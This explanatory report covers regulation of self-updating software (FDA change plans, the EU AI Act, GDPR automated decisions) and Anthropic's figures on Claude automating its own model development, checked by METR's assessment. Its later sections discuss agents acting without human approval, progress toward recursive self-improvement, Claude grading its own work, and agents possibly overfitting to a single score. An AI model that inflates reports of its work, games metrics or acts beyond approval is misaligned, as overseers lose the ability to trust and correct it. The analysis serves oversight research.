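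The manufacturer can't just choose an easier test, though. In a separate example about ventilator software, a manufacturer makes a change that its plan allows, but it needs a new application because it has to use a different standard for the correct answers. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application too, and a manufacturer that departs from its plan may face legal action, including seizure of the device. The email company's manager could let software relax the spam filter's 0.1% limit without asking anyone, but the manufacturer of a heart monitor can't do the equivalent.

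*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under a plan approved in advance to Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The retrained version had to meet the statistical targets set for the original device's sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The protocol also required a check that the new version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

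### Automatic updates and local updates

A plan must state whether software will make the changes automatically or whether people will be involved. It must also state whether every user will get the same change or whether versions will differ between hospitals or patients. For the intensive-care alarm, the possibilities are:

| | Every hospital gets the same version | Each hospital gets its own version |
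|---|---|---|
| People are involved | Engineers review the test results and release one model | Engineers review a model retrained for one hospital's patients |
| Software acts alone | Software tests a new model and sends it to every hospital | The system at each hospital retrains, tests and installs its own model |

The FDA defines a manual change so broadly that the label doesn't guarantee much supervision. The definition covers any process with a step that requires human input, action, review or decision-making. As written, this could include an update that a hospital technician installs by clicking a button, even if nobody has looked at the test results.

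A shared update is easier to test, but a fault in it can reach every hospital. Local updates limit the damage and can suit a hospital with unusual patients, but each hospital has less data. If the alarm's test used 40 emergencies from one hospital instead of 4,000 from many, the margin of error would be more than nine percentage points, so a result of 89.5% could not show that the model detects at least 88% of emergencies. If each of 300 hospitals had its own version, the manufacturer would also have to monitor 300 models.

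The FDA "will consider" plans with automatic updates, but describes them as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on how far such updates can go, and discuss them with the agency before applying. A manufacturer might let software adjust the alarm's threshold within a narrow range, but require an engineer to approve a new model.

### Few devices have plans

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 such devices authorised in 2024, of which 28, or 16.7%, had plans. Fifteen of the 28 were for radiology. A later study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University covering 2023 to 2025 also found that most manufacturers of AI devices did not use plans. The researchers called this a "missed opportunity", according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, a report by RAPS, a society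 for regulatory professionals.

One reason may be that a plan takes extra work before the manufacturer has earned anything from the device. If the FDA finds problems with the plan and the manufacturer can't resolve them, the agency may authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. A company in a hurry to start selling therefore has a reason to withdraw it.

Automatic retraining is currently much more common in app stores than in hospitals. It is unclear whether any authorised medical device may update with no person involved, and there appears to be no public count of plans that allow it. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after release, says that over 1,500 machine-learning devices had been authorised by June 2026 and that those on the market are generally locked. Even changes within an authorised plan need controlled testing.

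### Test data, slow harm and reporting

A plan depends on its tests, but outsiders often can't tell whom a manufacturer tested its device on. Of the public summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024, only 43.5% reported patients' sex and 15.5% their race or ethnicity, though the manufacturers may have had more data than they published. The FDA asks for test data that represent the intended patients and for checks on high-risk groups, but these are only recommendations. Under a plan, a gap in the test data can affect every later update as well as the original device.

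The records can also be misleading. Suppose the alarm sounds, a nurse treats the patient, and no crisis follows. If the manufacturer counts this as a false alarm, retraining will train the model not to sound the alarm for similar patients. The test could also score this mistake as correct, as with the spam filter that learned from missing clicks. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to justify how they decide each patient's true condition and, if clinicians decide, what information they see. A panel of doctors who knew about the nurse's treatment could recognise that the alarm was right.

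Gradual harm is harder to notice than a sudden failure. Suppose a hospital has 200 emergencies a year and the alarm's sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%. The alarm misses 30 emergencies instead of 20, which is less than one more a month, and staff already know that it misses some. Across 500 similar hospitals, that is 5,000 more missed emergencies a year. *AEGIS* says that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture this kind of decline, because manufacturers don't have to report a gradual loss of accuracy.

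The manufacturer could detect the decline by combining results from many hospitals. The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor their devices as they update them, and *From Bench to Bedside* notes that separate draft guidance from 2025 discusses monitoring for drift after release. Done well, this monitoring would answer much of the objection. However, manufacturers would need hospitals to share data on missed emergencies as well as alarms, and neither document makes monitoring compulsory by itself.

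The FDA may also learn little about routine updates. A manufacturer records each change in its own quality system and has to summarise past changes for the agency when it applies for a new authorisation. The FDA doesn't intend to reassess whether those changes were adequate. But the law lets the agency require manufacturers to report when a device doesn't work as intended under the plan, and the guidance recommends telling users about changes that affect them. A short public notice for each update, giving the test results and the groups tested, would cost manufacturers little compared with a new application and would let researchers look for problems across devices.

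Despite these weaknesses, locking every model would not necessarily be safer. A locked alarm can also lose accuracy as patients and equipment change, and the FDA's database would not show that decline either. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a surgeons' society white paper, argues that without well-designed plans, reviews could delay improvements that would help patients. The case for a plan is strongest when the manufacturer monitors results well enough to know whether an update has helped.

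### Approving a bounded set of changes

A customer who turns on automatic indexing in Azure approves a kind of change in advance instead of approving each index. The FDA does something similar for medical devices, but the manufacturer has to define the changes and the tests much more carefully. A database regains its speed when a bad index is removed, but if an update makes an alarm miss a patient's emergency, going back to the old version can't help that patient.

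| Question | People release each update | Software releases each update |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal and limits? | The manufacturer proposes them and the FDA authorises them | The same, preferably with narrower limits |
| What starts an action? | A trigger in the plan, such as new data or drift | The same |
| Who approves it? | The FDA approves the plan; the manufacturer's staff approve the release | The FDA approves the plan; software applies the release test |
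| Can the system change its goal, tests or powers? | No; changing the plan generally requires a new application | The same |
| Can a person stop and reverse it in time? | Staff can stop a release, but afterwards depend on monitoring | Usually only after release, if monitoring reveals the problem |

A manufacturer can get advance approval only if it can describe the changes and write the tests before seeing the results. This is feasible for an alarm that must detect 88% of emergencies. A plan that allowed "any change that improves patients' health" would give the FDA nothing specific to assess. Someone would still have to decide what counted as an improvement, and if software did that, it would be setting the test for its own release.

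## How EU law separates software tools from AI systems and automated decisions

The FDA's rules cover medical devices whether or not they contain AI. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers many industries but only AI, so its scope depends on which software counts as AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has a separate rule for decisions about people "based solely on automated processing". A bank's loan software can fall under both rules, one or neither.

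### Autonomy, adaptiveness and inference

The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and it infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain each part of this definition. The guidelines first appeared in February and reached their final form in July.

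The autonomy requirement excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. Software that needs someone to type in every input still passes if it produces an output that no person specified exactly. On Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, qualifying programs would range from those that only suggest an option to those that act without any human involvement.

Adaptiveness is optional because the definition uses the word "may". Both a locked medical model and a filter that retrains every night can be AI systems.

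That leaves inference as the main test for separating AI systems from other software. A system can meet this condition by learning from data, or by reasoning from facts and rules that experts have encoded. The learning can happen entirely during development, so a frozen model still counts. One of the Commission's examples is a spam filter trained on emails that people have labelled. The email company's filter is therefore an AI system whether an engineer or a program approves its releases.

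Now suppose the company instead deletes every message containing a word from a list that an employee wrote. This filter isn't an AI system, even though it deletes mail without anyone's approval. The definition is a poor guide to how independently software acts, since it does cover a trained model that only advises an engineer.

### A self-tuning database and a network allocator

The Act's preamble excludes software that runs on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The guidelines describe several kinds of software that can fall outside the definition:

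- **Basic data processing**, such as a database search for everyone who bought a product last month.
- **Help with mathematical optimisation**, such as a learned shortcut that speeds up part of a weather simulation.
- **Classical heuristics**, such as a chess program that evaluates positions by preset rules.
- **Simple prediction**, such as using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast.

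An ordinary database falls outside the EU's definition of an AI system, but a self-tuning one is a less clear case because it also chooses its own indexes. In its simplest form, Azure's service finds candidate indexes in records of past queries, tries them, and keeps those that help. This version is probably outside the definition too, because it follows rules that people wrote, and under the guidelines, trial and error under preset rules counts as a heuristic.

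The version that Ding and colleagues trained on past queries and Peloton, which uses neural networks to forecast traffic, are harder to classify because both learn from data. However, the Commission says that a system may be excluded if its automatic adjustments improve computational performance rather than the way it makes decisions. An index changes how fast a query runs but not its answer, so the exclusion seems to fit. It would not fit a language-model agent told to clean up customer records, because the agent decides whether to delete a customer's record.

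One example in the Commission's guidelines almost exactly matches a network resource allocator. It is a satellite system that uses machine learning to predict traffic and divide power and bandwidth between transponders. The Commission places it outside the definition of an AI system, even though it learns and may act without anyone approving each allocation.

The example applies only if the system performs about as well as established methods, and the guidelines give no threshold for this. Suppose one allocator carries 2% more traffic than the conventional method and its successor carries 30% more. The successor might be an AI system and the first not, although they do the same job in the same way. A threshold would be hard to choose. In Google's Autopilot, for example, the machine-learning method wasted somewhat less memory than the simpler one, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as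 similar performance.

AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is a short formula written by Gemini. If an engineer had written it, it would clearly be a rule defined by a natural person. Under the guidelines, however, how developers built a system matters as well as how it runs. Read literally, they could make the same line of code ordinary software or part of an AI system, depending on whether a person or a model wrote it. The optimisation exclusion might still cover the rule, since the rule allocates computing capacity much as the satellite system allocates bandwidth.

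The guidelines are also inconsistent. They list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that can make something an AI system, but exclude a chess program that uses search. The law firm CMS, in *"AI systems" within the meaning of the AI Act*, partly blames the legislation, arguing that lawmakers wanted to commit only to the absolute minimum.

The European Commission says that nobody can draw up a complete list of AI systems and that each system needs its own assessment. It describes its guidelines as non-binding and, in *Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, promises to update them as new cases arise. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the definition's meaning. More usefully, the Commission also says in the guidelines that the vast majority of AI systems have no duties under the Act. Wrongly including a database tuner would therefore usually place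 little burden on its maker. It would matter much more if a system that ranks job applicants were wrongly excluded, because the applicants would lose the Act's protections, such as its requirements for human oversight.

### Which systems have duties, and when

Most of the duties apply to "high-risk" systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE with input from members including Apple and Microsoft, describes the two categories of high-risk system. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. This includes many medical devices. The second covers a list of uses in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. The list also includes credit assessment (National Law Review).

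These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the start date for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. Software used only for performance optimisation or convenience no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A controller that only reduces a cooling plant's electricity bill would normally not qualify, but it might if its failure could overheat an operating theatre.

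Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk requirements until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Companies can keep selling new units of a type first sold before the date. A hiring system first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay in use at private companies for years without meeting the requirements. This spares companies from rebuilding products that were lawful when sold, but it also gives vendors a reason to delay redesigns that would make old systems safer.

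### When an update makes a new system

Once the rules apply, a developer must assess a high-risk system against the Act's requirements before selling it. A later change is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen in the first assessment and either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the assessed purpose. The law then treats the modified system as new, so it must be assessed again. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the developer's legal duties.

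Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 43*, changes to a system that keeps learning after release do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. This is close to the American plan for device updates.

Suppose the provider of a hiring system documents that it will retrain the model monthly on applications of the same kind, keeping accuracy at 85% or higher and the gap between the error rates for men and women at two percentage points or less. A new version with 86% accuracy and a one-point gap is within the plan, but one with 90% accuracy and a five-point gap is not, because the gap exceeds the limit.

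Schnurr works through a similar case. A retailer buys a system that ranks outside candidates for junior shop jobs. It then uses the system to choose which employees to promote, feeds it attendance records, and adds analysis of candidates' videos. That is very likely a substantial modification. Other changes are much less clear:

- The retailer retrains the model on the past year's applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between groups.
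- The retailer lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using a setting that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model underneath with a newer one.

The second change alters no code or training data, but it could affect more applicants than the other two. Much depends on how broadly the provider wrote its original assessment, and Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice, since a broad assessment takes more work at the start but saves repeat assessments later. If authorities accept vague assessments, the exemption could cover so many changes that the rule rarely applies. Schnurr recommends lists of changes that do and do not count, which EU guidance for medical software already provides. The European Commission is preparing guidelines on who is responsible after a modification, according to its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification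 of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

The definition does not distinguish between changes made by people and changes made by software. If an agent like Meta's REA redesigned a hiring model in a way not foreseen in the assessment, the new design would need a new assessment, even if each of the agent's steps had been small.

A change that passes the test can still cause harm. In another of Schnurr's cases, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and another to monitor for deterioration afterwards. To avoid false alarms, the second system monitors low-risk patients less closely. Suppose an update to the first system, covered by a plan, cuts the share of patients rated high-risk from 20% to 12%. The second system then applies looser alarm limits to a further 8% of patients, although nobody has modified it or tested it on the new ratings. This can happen even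 if each vendor follows the rules.

General-purpose systems cause a different problem, because they often have no assessed purpose to compare a change against. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a general chatbot has clearly chosen a high-risk purpose and becomes the provider. But an agent with access to a company's files might start comparing candidates as one step in a broader task, even though no one chose that purpose. Schnurr considers the current rule poorly suited to this case. The Commission's draft partly addresses it by treating high-risk uses as intended if a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider advertised the system for those uses.

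### Feedback loops

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers the kind of feedback loop that Ensign and colleagues found in predictive policing. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. They must also take measures against any loops that remain.

Sending some patrols to random areas might count as such a measure, but the article sets no numerical limit, so a regulator would have to judge whether the developer could reasonably have done more. It is also unclear whether the article covers a model that stays fixed for a year before engineers replace it with one trained on the records it helped create. That model does not learn while in use, but replacing it this way creates the same feedback loop more slowly.

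Developers may need to know people's ethnicity or health to detect such bias, but the GDPR restricts the use of that information. The 2026 amendment lets them use it where strictly necessary, under safeguards, and extends this permission beyond high-risk systems. The amendment specifically mentions cases in which outputs influence later inputs.

### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

*Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system in a safe state. The oversight should match the risks and the system's level of autonomy, so autonomy matters much more here than in the definition.

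Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A system that acts first and reports afterwards could comply if its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

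*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes an expert who complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. Article 14 partly addresses this objection by requiring developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But overseers can know about this tendency and still give in to it, and the article sets no minimum for how many errors they should catch.

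### SCHUFA and the credit score that counted as a decision

Under the GDPR, human involvement matters instead in how an organisation reaches a decision. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, for example when the person explicitly consents.

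A company could try to avoid Article 22 by splitting the work. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to banks. If only the bank's refusal counts as a decision, SCHUFA has only supplied information, and the bank can argue that its decision wasn't automated because an employee signed the letter.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* on 7 December 2023. It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

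The judges also worried about a gap in protection. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, a law firm's summary, explains that under a narrower reading of Article 22, SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell applicants about the logic behind their scores, and the bank would not have had that information to give. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* notes that, under the ruling, Article 22 binds the agency as well as the lender. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also treated the article as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains.

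A commentary on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog (2023) finds it less clear that a score can be a decision, and notes that the Court's conclusion depends on a factual finding about banks. That dependence is a weakness. Suppose one bank refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores, while another reads their payslips and refuses 600. SCHUFA runs the same software for both but probably makes automated decisions only for the first, so it cannot tell which rule applies by examining its own model.

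A third bank might refuse 850. An article on the legal site Mondaq raises the question of what "draws strongly" means in practice. A refusal rate can't fully settle this, because a careful employee might refuse nearly everyone with a low score for other reasons, such as having no income. The Court left national courts to decide such questions and whether a German exemption permits the scoring. The uncertainty is inconvenient for lenders, but a fixed figure would be easy to game. If the limit were 95%, a bank could approve 6% of low-scoring applicants at random and otherwise continue as before.

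### When human involvement is meaningful

Europe's data protection authorities said in joint guidelines in 2018 that routinely applying software's output without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

Suppose a bank employee reviews 400 proposed refusals in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. Her contract may let her overrule the score, but she barely has time to open an applicant's bank statements, let alone compare them with the application. If she sees only the score, more time would not help much. A colleague who reviews 20 applications a day, with the full file and no penalty for disagreeing with the score, has a much better claim to be making the decision.

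A lender could satisfy Article 14 and still be making automated decisions under Article 22. Its software might have the clear explanations, override and stop button that Article 14 requires, but staff might never use them.

### One loan under two laws

The AI Act's definition concerns how a system works. Article 22 concerns what people do with its output. The 2026 amendment leaves the GDPR's rule on automated decisions intact, so complying with one law does not excuse a company from the other. For a bank that decides on consumer loans, once the high-risk rules apply, the combinations are:

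| How the bank produces the score | Staff follow it almost every time | Staff weigh the whole application |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained on past loans | High-risk AI system and automated decision | High-risk AI system only |
| A points table written by employees | Automated decision only | Neither |

A bank's points table might deduct ten points for each missed payment and refuse anyone who scores below 50. An applicant it wrongly rejects is no better off than one wrongly rejected by a neural network, which is the best argument for a rule that applies regardless of the technology. But the AI Act's approach has a practical advantage, because an authority can examine a model before anyone uses it. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the authority has to find out how the bank makes its decisions in practice.

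Whether a decision counts as automated can also change without any change to the software. Suppose a bank's staff at first overturn 15% of the refusals that a trained model proposes. The bank then doubles their caseload, and within two years they overturn 0.5%. The model's status under the AI Act hasn't changed, but its refusals may have become automated decisions. The bank might not know this unless it counts how often its staff disagree with the score.

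## AI agents in model development at Anthropic

Like the bank, an AI company may not know how many decisions its staff still make, because agents now do much of its research. Anthropic's agents run on its own model, Claude, and, unlike Meta's REA, help build the next version of the model they run on.

If AI agents took over enough of model development, the result would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledged in June 2026 that the company had not reached this point. Judging how close a company is requires first working out what building a model involves.

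### A list of AI research tasks

Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks, but its entries are too broad for studying AI R&D. The entry closest to a researcher at an AI company lists tasks like analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything the researcher does. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, proposes a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six categories.

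The categories follow the research cycle. One of them, "Run", includes watching a training run for problems, maintaining a large cluster of machines, and keeping the public service working. The researchers split a task when they expected AI to take over two parts of it at very different times. They also went into more detail on tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a promising training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

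Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The quoted words in the table are Epoch AI's.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adds nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Helps now and then, for example by looking things up | Work much as before |
| 2, "Assists" | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the driving and review everything |
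| 3, "Collaborates" | Does "large chunks under close human direction" | Still make "calls" and stitch "things together" |
| 4, "Leads" | Completes "most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" | Supervise, correct the course and approve "outputs" |
| 5, "Autonomous" | Works "end to end" | "Little or no human involvement" |

A crashed training run illustrates the difference between the levels. At level 3, an engineer tells the agent which logs to search and decides what the results mean. At level 4, she asks it to find out why the run crashed, and checks the fix. At level 5, the agent notices the crash, repairs the run and restarts it, possibly without the engineer ever hearing about it.

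The scale combines an agent's ability with how much the company lets it do without approval, which Zheng and colleagues treat separately. A task may stay at level 4 because the agent still makes mistakes, or because the company insists on approving work that the agent could finish alone. A move to level 5 could therefore mean that the model improved or that the company stopped requiring approval. Level 4 also includes both tasks where an engineer studies the output for an hour and tasks where an engineer approves it at a glance.

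Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective and asks readers to report missing tasks. Its researchers also doubt that a fully automated laboratory would need every task on the list. For instance, AI systems might not need memos that summarise results for colleagues, and they might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all.

### Claude "leads" 26% of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish figures that use this scale. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, and that Anthropic will publish such measures regularly. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that the 26% is for August, up from under 1% in February. It also reports that over 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, and that Claude did none of the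 measured work fully autonomously.

So at least 64% of the work was at level 3, where people still make the decisions and combine the parts. AI was heavily involved, but the laboratory was far from autonomous.

To get these figures, Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them under 542 headings, ranging from broad to specific, with 378 in the most specific tier. Claude then investigated how each kind of task gets done and how much of it AI does, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level.

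The obvious weakness is that Claude rates Claude's work. If the model tends to overstate what agents contribute, a second copy used as the evaluator may well do the same and so fail to correct the error. Having people rate a random sample of the same tasks would show how large the error is.

The sample may also favour the work that Claude does best, because code leaves a complete record, while a conversation in which two researchers decide to abandon a line of work may leave one line in Slack or nothing.

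Agents also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years, and nobody would have spent that long on it. Such work can raise Claude's share of tasks without reducing the number that people lead. If people on a team lead 80 tasks and Claude leads 20, adding 20 such tasks to Claude's work raises its share from 20% to 33%, while people still lead 80.

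The scale also partly explains why the share rose so quickly from under 1% to 26%. If many tasks sat just below the line between "collaborates" and "leads" in February, a modest improvement in the model could have pushed many of them over it at once. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd that extends Anthropic's data. In this projection, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. This could turn out right, but the share at level 5 was still zero in August, and growth in the share at level 4 is weak evidence about when people will stop approving the work.

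Anthropic's release also covered how it monitors its agents and how it divides computing power between AI research and safety research. Anthropic measured this division over one week, from 13 to 20 July 2026. It noted that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure how much effort goes into safety. One week is also a small sample. If a safety team uses 10 of 100 units of computing power and a large training run adds another 100, the team's share falls from 10% to 5% even though its work hasn't changed. Figures for a whole year, alongside the number of people working on safety, would be more informative.

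### Eight times as much code

The June report uses simpler measures. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

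Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity rather than quality. Faster coding also speeds up only part of an engineer's job. If an engineer spends half her time writing code and Claude makes that half eight times faster, she works only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if the code took no time, she could work at most twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into it because agents now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

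In a March 2026 poll, 130 research staff gave a median estimate that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The estimate covered projects they would have worked on anyway, so it excluded extra chores they would not have done without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because research by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

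Claude's work has also improved, at least as judged by another copy of Claude, which reads each coding session and decides whether the agent clearly succeeded without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, a rise of 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days.

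That engineer got her answer quickly, but she learned less about the cluster than she would have in three days of searching. An Anthropic employee quoted in the report describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

### Faster training code

Anthropic runs the same test on each new model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

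The figure of 52 depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Google's experience supports the warning, since AlphaEvolve sped up one program by a much larger percentage than the 1% it cut from Gemini's total training time. The comparison between models is more useful because they all started with the same code. It shows a very large improvement in one year on a task with a fixed goal and an exact measure of success.

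### Agents that ran a research project

In a harder test, which Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents did research without anyone telling them which experiments to run. They studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which bears on how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves.

The project had a floor, which was how well the weak supervisor did alone, and a ceiling, which was how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap between them that a method recovered:

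$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97%. If the gap ran from 60% to 80% correct answers, the researchers would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with other agents working in parallel, and tried again. They worked 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour. Two people working 40-hour weeks would have put in 80 hours, a tenth as much, so the result doesn't show that an agent is a better researcher per hour. But a company can run many agents at once, and one person would need 20 weeks to work 800 hours.

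People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment within those limits. Anthropic describes setting the direction as the only meaningful human role.

The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The agents ran many experiments against one score, so they may have found tricks that work only in the small models they used. Anthropic could find out only by trying the method elsewhere, which is a good reason for people to keep control of the final test.

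### Choosing the next step

The human researchers' remaining advantage is in judgement, such as deciding which problem to work on, which result to trust and when to give up. To try to measure part of this, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

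Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so the 64% figure doesn't show that the model has better judgement than its users. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. If researchers go wrong at one moment in ten, the model's suggestion would be rated better about 24% of the time overall. While the work is going on, it isn't yet known which moments those are.

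Despite this evidence, a sceptic could argue that judgement is what matters, and that an agent without it is only a fast assistant. Anthropic answers that great new ideas come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is largely true of recent AI, but small steps also require judgement. An agent that writes experiments ten times faster still needs processors to run them, so someone has to decide which ones are worth running.

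### Eleven weeks inside the company

All of these figures come from Anthropic itself. The main outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people full time. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

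METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

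Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend because they continue the steeper trend, but outsiders can't test them and have to rely on METR's account. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

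The qualifier "well-specified" is important. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration might apply only to tasks that software can grade, not to messy tasks that are harder to define. For example, models could improve twice as fast at passing software tests without improving twice as fast at deciding what the software should do.

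METR also understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of zero at level 5. But Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

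Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster, which is a fair reason, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and state where they depended on redacted material. An outsider who doubts the doubling can check the benchmark analysis but must rely on METR for most of the rest.

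### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR confidently ruled out one ordinary explanation for Anthropic's speedup, that it used more computing power to train each model. METR guessed that AI's help accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. On a simple reading, the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI would account for about 0.7 of that 0.9 increase.

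Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for this judgement are redacted. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, did not see the unredacted version, and wrote in a personal capacity. She argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers far more than twofold.

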